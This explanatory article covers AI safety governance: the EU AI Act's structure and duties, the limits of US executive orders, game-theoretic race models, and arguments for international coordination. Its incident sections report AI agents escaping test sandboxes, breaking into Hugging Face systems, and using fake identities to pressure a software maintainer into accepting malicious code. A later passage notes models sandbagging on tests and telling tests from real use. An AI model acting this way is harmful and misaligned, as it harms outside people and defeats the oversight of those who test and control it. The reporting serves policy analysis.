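# Global coordination on AI safety: the EU AI Act and US executive action

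## What the EU AI Act and US executive orders are

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through a law, the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places binding duties on companies according to the risk their AI poses. The United States has no comparable federal law. Its presidents have acted mostly through executive orders, which are written instructions to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. President Biden signed a broad order on AI in October 2023 (the 2023 order). President Trump revoked it in January 2025 and signed a new order on June 2, 2026 (the June 2026 order). Under the June 2026 order, companies can choose to give the government access to their most capable models before release.

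A small number of companies, most of them American, build the leading AI models and offer them in both the EU and the US. The same model is therefore subject to both sets of rules, and much of the debate about international AI safety is about how well two such different instruments can work together.

### Frontier models and the harms at issue

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means the model can do many tasks, from writing software to answering medical questions, and other companies can build it into their products. "Frontier" is a relative term, so a model that led the field in 2024 no longer qualifies in 2026.

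The AI Act and the June 2026 US order use different tests to identify the most advanced models, so a model could meet one test and not the other. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, the Act has specific rules for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" that could pose a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk arising from what the most advanced models can do. The US order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), considers only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify as a "covered frontier model".

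Safety policy for these models is meant to prevent misuse, accidents and loss of human control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), which had more than 100 contributing experts, surveys the evidence on all three. Misuse includes cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that frontier models can find unknown software flaws, write working attacks on them and run complex operations with little human input. The evidence on weapons is less settled. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the international report found substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the real-world risk, because such weapons remain hard to produce. Accidents are unintended failures, such as flawed code or misleading medical advice. Loss of control, according to a summary of the report by the security professionals'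 association ASIS International, is a hypothesised case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The report also has a category of "systemic risks", which differs from the AI Act's similarly named concept and which IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, describes as effects on labour markets and human autonomy.

### How the EU makes a regulation, and whom it binds

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the European Union, made up of ministers from the member states, then examine and amend the proposals. The Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure* sets out the steps. Parliament adopts its position first. If the Council approves that position, the proposal becomes law. If the Council amends it, the text returns to Parliament for a second reading, for which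 each institution has three months, extendable by one. If they still disagree, the text goes to a Conciliation Committee, and the proposal fails if no common text is agreed. Negotiators from the three institutions can meet informally at any stage, in sessions known as trilogues, but each institution must then formally approve what they agree. More than 85% of laws under this procedure pass at the end of the first reading or the beginning of the second.

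The AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to final approval. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council agreed its general approach in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. Negotiations between the three institutions, known as trilogues, produced a deal on December 9, 2023. Parliament approved the text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. European Sources Online dates that vote to March 13, 2024 and the Council's approval to May 21.

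The rules that matter most for frontier models were added to the Act by amendment. The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems into risk categories. The Council added provisions for AI that can serve many purposes and explicitly excluded national security, defence and military uses. Parliament added a layered regime for general-purpose AI. The obvious example was ChatGPT, which had appeared after the Commission's proposal.

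The EU AI Act is a regulation, which EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) defines as "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". A directive, the EU's other main type of law, sets a result that each country must write into its own statutes. National parliaments do not have to pass a regulation again, and a company has the same duties under it in Lisbon as in Helsinki. EUR-Lex's *European Union regulations* explains that a regulation can also create rights and obligations that people invoke directly before national courts. Enforcement is less uniform, since national authorities and EU bodies share the work. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

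The EU AI Act covers companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and users of AI systems based outside the EU when people in the EU use the systems' output. For example, a developer in San Francisco with customers in the EU has to comply.

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, according to the law firm Cooley, but its duties apply in stages. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the dates: February 2, 2025 for the prohibitions, August 2, 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models and August 2, 2026 for most of the rest. To move some of those dates, EU governments and Parliament had to pass another regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) records as an act of Parliament and Council of July 8, 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which are AI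 systems whose uses, such as hiring or border control, carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. It also added prohibitions, including one on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate material, which apply from December 2, 2026, according to the law firm Abreu Advogados. The Commission can amend a law on its own only where that law delegates the power, and then only in "non-essential elements".

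### What an executive order can and cannot do

A president can issue an executive order without a vote. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer from the research service of the US Congress, describes the usual process. An agency or White House official writes a draft, the Office of Management and Budget circulates it to other agencies for comment, Justice Department lawyers check its legality, and the president signs it. This process is customary, and presidents have issued significant orders without following it. A valid order has the force of law, but an order is valid only if it rests on a power the president already has from the Constitution or an act of Congress.

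Presidents most often use executive orders to direct federal agencies. The June 2026 order, for example, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and other bodies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme for early access to models.

A president can also set terms for companies that sell to the government. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contracts to include a clause obliging the contractor to post a notice that employees need not join a union. The clause did not apply to companies that did no federal business. Courts can block such orders. In 1996 a federal appeals court struck down one that barred contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers.

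The strongest orders use powers that Congress has delegated to the president. The Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate materials and services for the national defence. In April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump invoked it to keep meat and poultry plants running. Such orders can apply to private companies that have no contract with the government, because a statute authorizes them.

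Without such a statute, an order gives the president little power over private companies. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, President Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure, and the power to make law belongs to Congress. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion set out the test courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the action goes against Congress's will. Congress has legislated little on AI safety, so an order that imposed new duties on every developer would probably fall, at best, into the uncertain middle category.

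A president therefore cannot use an executive order to create a new crime, or a general duty for companies, unless an existing power covers it. The president also cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) derives this limit from Congress's control of appropriations. The June 2026 order stays within these limits. Its section on criminals calls for the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws, including the one on computer fraud. The whole order is subject to available appropriations, and one clause states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them.

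Presidents can also ask companies for promises, which requires no legal power. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed a pledge at the White House (the White House accord) to adopt internal controls and outside audits. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is not an executive order and carries no penalties.

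An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, unless a president revokes it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. Revocation is by far the easiest of these. The standard example is President George H. W. Bush's 1992 order on union notices, which President Clinton reversed in 1993, President George W. Bush restored in 2001 and President Obama reversed again in 2009, each within weeks of taking office.

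Congress acts less often. In 1993 it declared that an order setting up a fetal tissue bank "shall not have any legal effect". But a president who supports an order can veto such a bill, and one study that Richards cites suggests that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of orders. Congress can also refuse to fund an order's execution, but it cannot cancel an order that rests on a power that belongs to the president alone, such as recognizing foreign governments. It can also make an order last by writing it into statute. After Congress did this with a series of sanctions orders against Russia, presidents could no longer lift those sanctions with a new order and had to follow the procedure in the law.

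### Four degrees of international alignment

Governments can bring their AI rules closer together by sharing information, adopting common standards, recognising each other's tests or signing a binding treaty. To see how these differ, suppose the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests models by agreement with their developers, finds that a new model can break into well-defended networks.

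If the two sides only share information, CAISI tells the AI Office in Brussels what it found, and each side does what its own rules allow. With common standards, both bodies would measure hacking ability by the same method and report it in the same format, so their scores could be compared. Each could still insist on running the test itself, and they could disagree about which score is too dangerous. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), also known as the Paris Call, covers both kinds of cooperation. Its signatories undertake to share timely information on serious incidents and to develop common technical standards for evaluating frontier models.

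Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts tests or certificates issued in another. Here the AI Office would accept CAISI's report instead of running its own test. The developer would avoid a second round of work and the two sets of rules could remain different, but European officials would have to trust American testers.

A binding treaty would oblige governments to one another under international law, for example to require such a test before any release. It would not necessarily bind companies at home, and in the United States a president cannot always make it do so alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which Richards discusses, the president had issued a memorandum to carry out a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The United States had agreed in the United Nations Charter to comply with that court's decisions, but the Supreme Court held that the memorandum was not directly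 enforceable in US law because it drew on no power from the Constitution or Congress. An AI treaty could likewise need an act of Congress before it bound American developers.

Harmonisation means making the rules of different jurisdictions the same, or compatible enough that the same compliance work satisfies them all. Common standards are one way to harmonise rules, and a treaty can require harmonisation. Mutual recognition can save a company much of the same effort while the rules remain different.

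### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs the 2023 order |
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| August 2, 2025 | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models begin to apply |
| June 2, 2026 | President Trump signs the June 2026 order |
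| July 27, 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| September 29, 2026 | President Trump and heads of major AI companies sign the White House accord |
| November 9, 2026 | Governments and AI companies sign the Paris Call |
| December 2, 2026 | The prohibitions added by the Digital Omnibus begin to apply |

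## Why experts say AI safety needs international participation

In September 2026 the United Nations (UN) Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure".

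People who want countries to work together on AI safety make five main arguments: harm from AI can cross borders, competition discourages safety work, developers can move to places with weaker rules, testing expertise and incident data are scarce, and most countries have no say over the companies whose models could harm them. Some of these problems require more cooperation than others. Governments can pool incident data without agreeing on any rules, but stopping a competitive race takes enforceable rules.

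### Harm crosses borders

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that AI acting outside human control is a danger "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). His argument depends on the premise that a country cannot keep the harm out with its own laws. This is most plausible for cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and less plausible for a flawed hiring tool, because a government can stop local employers from using it.

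In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues point out that companies often deploy AI systems outside the country where they built them, so the people harmed may live somewhere else. They name four problems that are harder to solve without strong coordination:

- One country's AI can impose costs on another.
- Firms can relocate to avoid strict rules.
- Some governments have much less capacity to oversee AI than others.
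- Incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

A few models, mostly from the US and China, are also used in healthcare, finance and education products around the world, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once. The report recommends no particular policy, but it does list drawbacks of coordination. Countries give up some sovereignty and room to experiment, and negotiations between governments with different priorities can take a long time.

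A July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, shows how a model can affect people far from where it runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

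A British agency was running American companies' models, and the agents acted on GitHub, an American platform with users worldwide. No single government had authority over the tester, the developers and everyone the agents might contact.

The incident is weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Errors in some of the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve by the intended route, and AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent believed its actions were real. The remedies, tighter network controls and live monitoring of tests, were also domestic. Britain could adopt them without a treaty, but people in other countries had to rely on Britain to do so.

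According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database.

### Competition rewards skipping safety work

A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure on countries, which may put off safety measures if they think other countries are not adopting comparable ones. The argument depends on countries valuing getting ahead more than avoiding the extra risk to themselves.

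A simple game with two countries shows how this can happen. Each country decides whether its developers must test new models before release. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 50, 50 | 15, 55 |
| **A skips** | 55, 15 | 20, 20 |

If B tests, A gets 50 by testing and 55 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 15 by testing and 20 by skipping. Whatever B does, A gains 5 by skipping, and the same is true of B. So both skip and get 20 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

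The payoffs can be read as a base of 50 adjusted for two effects. When a country skips testing, the added risk of an accident lowers each country's payoff by 15. A country that skips alone also takes the lead, which adds 20 to its payoff and subtracts 20 from the other's. The lone skipper gets 50 − 15 + 20 = 55, and the other gets 50 − 15 − 20 = 15. If both skip, neither leads, and each gets 50 − 15 − 15 = 20. A country's gain from skipping is the value of the lead minus its own share of the harm, or 20 − 15 = 5.

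Now suppose the countries agree to impose a cost of 10 on any country that skips.

| Situation | Payoffs if the other country tests | Payoffs if the other country skips |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, lead worth 20 | Test 50, skip 55 | Test 15, skip 20 |
| Cost of 10, lead worth 20 | Test 50, skip 45 | Test 15, skip 10 |
| Cost of 10, lead worth 40 | Test 50, skip 65 | Test −5, skip 10 |

With the penalty in place, each country does better by testing, whatever the other does. Any penalty above 5 would have this effect, as long as the countries can enforce it.

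The agreement fails if the value of the lead rises from 20 to 40. A country that skips alone then gets 75 before the penalty, and the other gets −5. With a penalty of 10, skipping is again the better choice, and only a penalty above 25 would prevent it. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while governments do not yet see leadership in AI as decisive.

Bengio doubts that developers are as trapped as such a game implies. "The race is not a law of nature," he told the Council, saying that companies choose to race and could slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Some recent evidence supports this. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported him (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist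 scheme'*). All three run American companies, however, so this is only weak evidence of what Chinese developers would do.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a more general model of the same problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The assumptions are as follows:

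- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins the race.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely.

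Enmity between teams is written as e. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The variable µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a team gains little by giving up safety.

The model is easiest to solve when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so the benefit is εse/µ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/n. In equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, the benefit equals the cost. Solving for s gives:

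**s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), when µ is less than en.**

When µ is en or more, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the probability of disaster is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), as long as µ is below en − e + 1. If all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. The probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. Other formulas apply at higher values of µ. With enmity at its maximum (e = 1), the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

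| What the teams know | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. With two teams, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.75 cuts the probability of disaster from 50% to 33%. More teams usually raise the risk, although they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. An unexpected finding is that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

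Armstrong and colleagues suggest policies based on this, including building trust between nations, merging rival projects and agreeing on common aims. Their model does not show that governments or companies behave this way. It also assumes a single race with one winner, but several developers have so far released competing frontier models one after another. Teams have less reason to take extreme risks if second place is still worth having.

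### Developers can move to places with weaker rules

Companies sometimes relocate to avoid strict rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. OpenAI has warned that this practice will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race. OpenAI was arguing against burdensome rules at home, but the same warning can also support international rules, because a developer would gain nothing by moving if every major jurisdiction had similar requirements. Both arguments assume that a developer can move cheaply and still reach its customers.

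Cryptocurrency companies came close to meeting those conditions. In July 2017 US regulators published a report that made it riskier to sell new digital tokens from the United States. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) explains that sellers then had reason to shift to Europe because buyers anywhere could take part online and moving probably cost little. A frontier AI developer has more to move, since it depends on large data centres and scarce specialists, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

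Companies also gain little by moving when a law applies wherever their customers are. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites the AI Act's reach beyond the EU as an example of a rule meant to prevent such avoidance. Even under a single law, though, companies may look for the most lenient regulator. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) discusses the sandboxes that EU countries run, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Some developers may choose the sandbox they expect to be least strict.

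The argument is therefore fairly weak for rules on selling models, at least in large markets that developers do not want to lose. It is stronger for rules on training and internal testing, because a developer can do both in a country with few rules before it offers the model to anyone. Several of the 2026 incidents happened during tests.

### Testing expertise and incident data are scarce

UN Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). His argument assumes that what one country learns from a test or an accident helps another prevent accidents, which is plausible because many countries use the same models.

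Few organisations outside the companies can study frontier models closely. Developers keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private, and independent researchers cannot afford to reproduce a frontier model. AISI can switch off a developer's filters during a test because developers treat it as a trusted partner. A government without such an institute has to rely on results from elsewhere.

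The incidents of 2026 suggest how pooling information could help. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated environment of an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident in May, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. AISI admits that it did not reconsider its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved. If an account of the May incident had been shared promptly, AISI might have reconsidered the policy before July.

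Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for fast, accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission made a similar request that month in the Call for Control.

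Sharing also has risks. Details of how an agent broke into a system could help an attacker. Armstrong and colleagues' result on information also suggests that news of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Governments could try to share safety lessons without revealing how capable a model is, but this is difficult in practice because a report that a model broke into a well-defended network also reveals what the model can do.

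### Countries that bear the risk have no say

Guterres also argues that every country should have a voice in governing AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he pointed to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all countries can take part, and to a UN scientific panel that gives them the same evidence. This argument rests on the moral premise that people exposed to a serious risk should have some say over it.

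Most governments have little direct influence over frontier developers. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that about 65% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States and 24% from China. Many governments now want to be heard on AI. The Center on International Cooperation notes that 128 of 194 national statements at the UN General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from five in 2022.

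Countries could also act separately. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, calls on every country to license AI developers and bar companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. This would give a market as large as the EU real influence. A small country that barred a developer might lose more than the developer would, and its people would still face attacks by foreigners using the same model. Small countries therefore have more to gain from negotiating together.

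The US government offers its partners access to AI. Kratsios told the Council that the United States wants allies to "share in the benefits". Access could help countries that lack AI of their own, but it would not give them influence over how developers manage the risks.

### The objection that slowing down helps China

President Trump has said that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On this view, safety rules that slow American companies give China an advantage. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the 2023 order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", as quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. When Amodei called for a slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious national security risk.

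In the two-country game, the objection is right about a country that tests alone, which gets 15 while its rival gets 55. But this is a reason to bring the rival into an agreement rather than to go without one.

China's willingness to participate is uncertain. It does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that AI should always remain under human control, and the two governments set up a channel to discuss its risks and benefits. Yet neither China nor the United States backed the Call for Control when it appeared. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because of the value they place on AI in their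 rivalry.

A different reply is that the United States can do safety testing and still keep its lead. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a Senate committee, said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could close the gap. If so, export controls affect the lead more than a few weeks of testing would. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these controls. The argument is also weaker for a long pause, which would give a rival much more time to catch up.

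### The objection that nobody can verify compliance

An agreement is of little use if a country can break it unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so an inspector who sees only the public model may miss the more dangerous one. Some rules decide which models to cover by how much computing power was used to train them. This measure has become less informative because developers can now improve results by giving a model more computing power while it answers.

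Checking that a developer ran the agreed tests is easier than proving that its model is safe. Inspectors with access to a company's records, staff and internal models could check this even while the tests remain imperfect. Amodei asked the Security Council for systems that let governments assess frontier models and verify commitments. The Call for Control raised the possibility of an international institution that could "enable verification". These are proposals, and carrying them out would require rival governments to let outsiders see some of their most sensitive technology.

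Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. In the two-country game, a penalty of 10 deters a country that would gain 5 by skipping as long as the chance of detection is above 50%. When the lead is worth 40, the gain from skipping is 25, and a penalty of 10 is too small even if detection is certain. A penalty of 60 would work if the chance of detection were above about 42%. Countries can make up for weaker inspections with heavier penalties, but only if they can impose those penalties on a major power.

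### The objection that common rules entrench large companies

Safety rules impose fixed costs, such as specialists and auditors, that burden small companies more than large ones. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for common standards, which their companies could probably meet more easily than a new competitor could. Bengio acknowledged to the Council that many people see the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt. According to Stanciuc, he answered that independent experts had confirmed the behaviour of the AI agents. This supports the claim that the danger is real, but the companies could still benefit from the rules they propose.

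Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare most small companies, because frontier developers are already very large. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of developing the leading models has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continues. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 1% to the cost of a $500 million model and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Common rules can also help newcomers, who would otherwise have to meet a different set in each country.

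The objection remains serious if the rules also cover smaller models, or if the largest companies help design tests that suit their own products.

### The objection that varied rules teach more

Governments do not yet know which AI rules work best. If countries try different ones, they can compare the results and copy what succeeds. A single global rule would prevent that comparison, and any mistake in it would affect everyone. The mistake could also be slow to correct, since legislation takes years while the best AI systems improve from month to month. Bengio and colleagues say the drawbacks of international coordination include losing regulatory experimentation and the freedom to fit rules to local institutions.

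The Trump administration also objects on grounds of sovereignty. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reports. Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue must not turn into global governance.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries can coordinate without adopting identical regulations. With common standards, they could still set their own limits and penalties, and their experiments with different rules would be more informative. If two countries define an incident differently, it is hard to tell from their incident figures whose rules work better.

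How much countries' AI rules should vary also depends on who is harmed if the rules fail. Loose rules on AI in hiring would mostly harm the country that tries them, while much of the harm from loose rules on models that can break into computer networks abroad would fall on people in other countries.

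## How the AI Act sorts AI systems by risk

Much of the AI Act concerns uses of AI that mainly affect people inside the EU, such as hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission's *AI Act* describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices. It allows companies to sell high-risk systems that meet detailed requirements, and it requires them to disclose certain other uses, such as chatbots, to the people who encounter them. It imposes almost no duties on most remaining systems. The rules for general-purpose models are separate from these levels.

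The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a system and sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it in their work. If a US company sells its CV-screening software to a German employer, and the software scores and ranks candidates for a recruiter, the US company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, each with its own legal test. One is social scoring, or rating people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It is banned if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A welfare office would break this rule if it cut someone's benefits because of a score based on their social media posts. Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. For example,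 a call centre could not use software to track whether its staff sound angry.

CV screening is not on the list. But if the US company added video interviews that scored how enthusiastic applicants looked, that feature would probably fall under the ban on emotion recognition.

The Digital Omnibus added the ninth ban, which has applied since December 2, 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Under the text that EUR-Lex publishes, a provider breaks the ban in either of two cases:

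- The system's intended purpose is to produce such material.
- The system foreseeably and repeatably produces it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

The first case includes an app that its maker advertises for undressing people in photographs. The second includes a general image generator that produces the same pictures on request, with no effective filter. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for that purpose.

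### High-risk systems

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use.

To meet the product test, an AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or be such a product itself. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body. The listed laws include those on lifts and toys (Skadden, *AI Act Update*, 2026). AI that stops a lift when something blocks the door could qualify, as could AI that guides a surgical robot. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only shortens waiting times for a lift does not count unless its failure would endanger someone.

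The test for intended use depends on a list in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and border control, and names specific uses within each, such as marking exams or assessing whether a person should get a loan. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool that assesses only companies' credit is not high-risk, because the listed use concerns people. The list is exhaustive, but the Act delegates to the Commission the power to add to it.

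A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use by showing that the system poses no significant risk. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for a human assessment. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, meaning they automatically use personal data to evaluate things like performance at work, can never be exempt.

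The US company's software is high-risk because Annex III lists systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. It doesn't qualify for the exemption because it profiles each applicant. A tool that only removed duplicate applications might qualify. *Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, warns employers that such software is still high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision.

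### What the provider must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original text of the Act, contains the main duties, which amount to seven steps for the US company.

1. **Risk management.** The company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the software against thresholds it has set in advance. One risk is that the software ranks women lower because they have more career breaks. The company must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. It repeats this work throughout the product's life.
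2. **Data.** The data for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A company that trained its software on American CVs would need to check how it handles German vocational qualifications. To find and correct bias, it may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin, but only under strict conditions and if other data would not work.
3. **Documentation.** The company writes a technical file on the design, data and tests, and keeps it for ten years. The software must record events automatically. The employer also needs instructions that explain the software's limits.
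4. **Human oversight.** A recruiter must be able to understand the scores well enough to question them, override them or stop using the software. The company also has to make the software suitably accurate, robust and secure.
5. **Conformity assessment.** The company checks the software and its own quality management system against the Act's requirements. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which EU law also requires on products such as toys.
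6. **Registration.** The company enters itself and the software in an EU database. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there.
7. **Monitoring after sale.** The company collects information on how the software performs and corrects faults. It must report serious incidents, which can include breaches of anti-discrimination law, generally within 15 days of learning of them. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

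No outside body checks any of these steps before the US company sells its software to the employer. The company certifies the software itself, as providers do for almost every use in Annex III, though authorities can demand the technical file later.

Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only Annex III systems that can need an outside assessment. Providers may assess these systems themselves if they have fully applied the relevant European technical standards, but most of those standards are not yet available. For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow standards. They can still do so for products containing high-risk AI if they also follow standards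 or official specifications that cover the AI requirements.

### What the employer must do

The German employer must follow the instructions and have the software supervised by someone with the training and authority to overrule it. If the employer controls the input data, such as the job criteria, it must make sure the data is relevant. It must keep the software's logs for at least six months. If it suspects a serious risk, it must stop using the software and inform the provider and the authorities.

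The employer must tell applicants that it is using the software to help make decisions about them. If the software will also assess existing staff, for example for promotion, the employer must tell them and their representatives beforehand. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision. Public bodies must also assess such a system's effect on fundamental rights before they start using it, but ordinary private employers do not have to.

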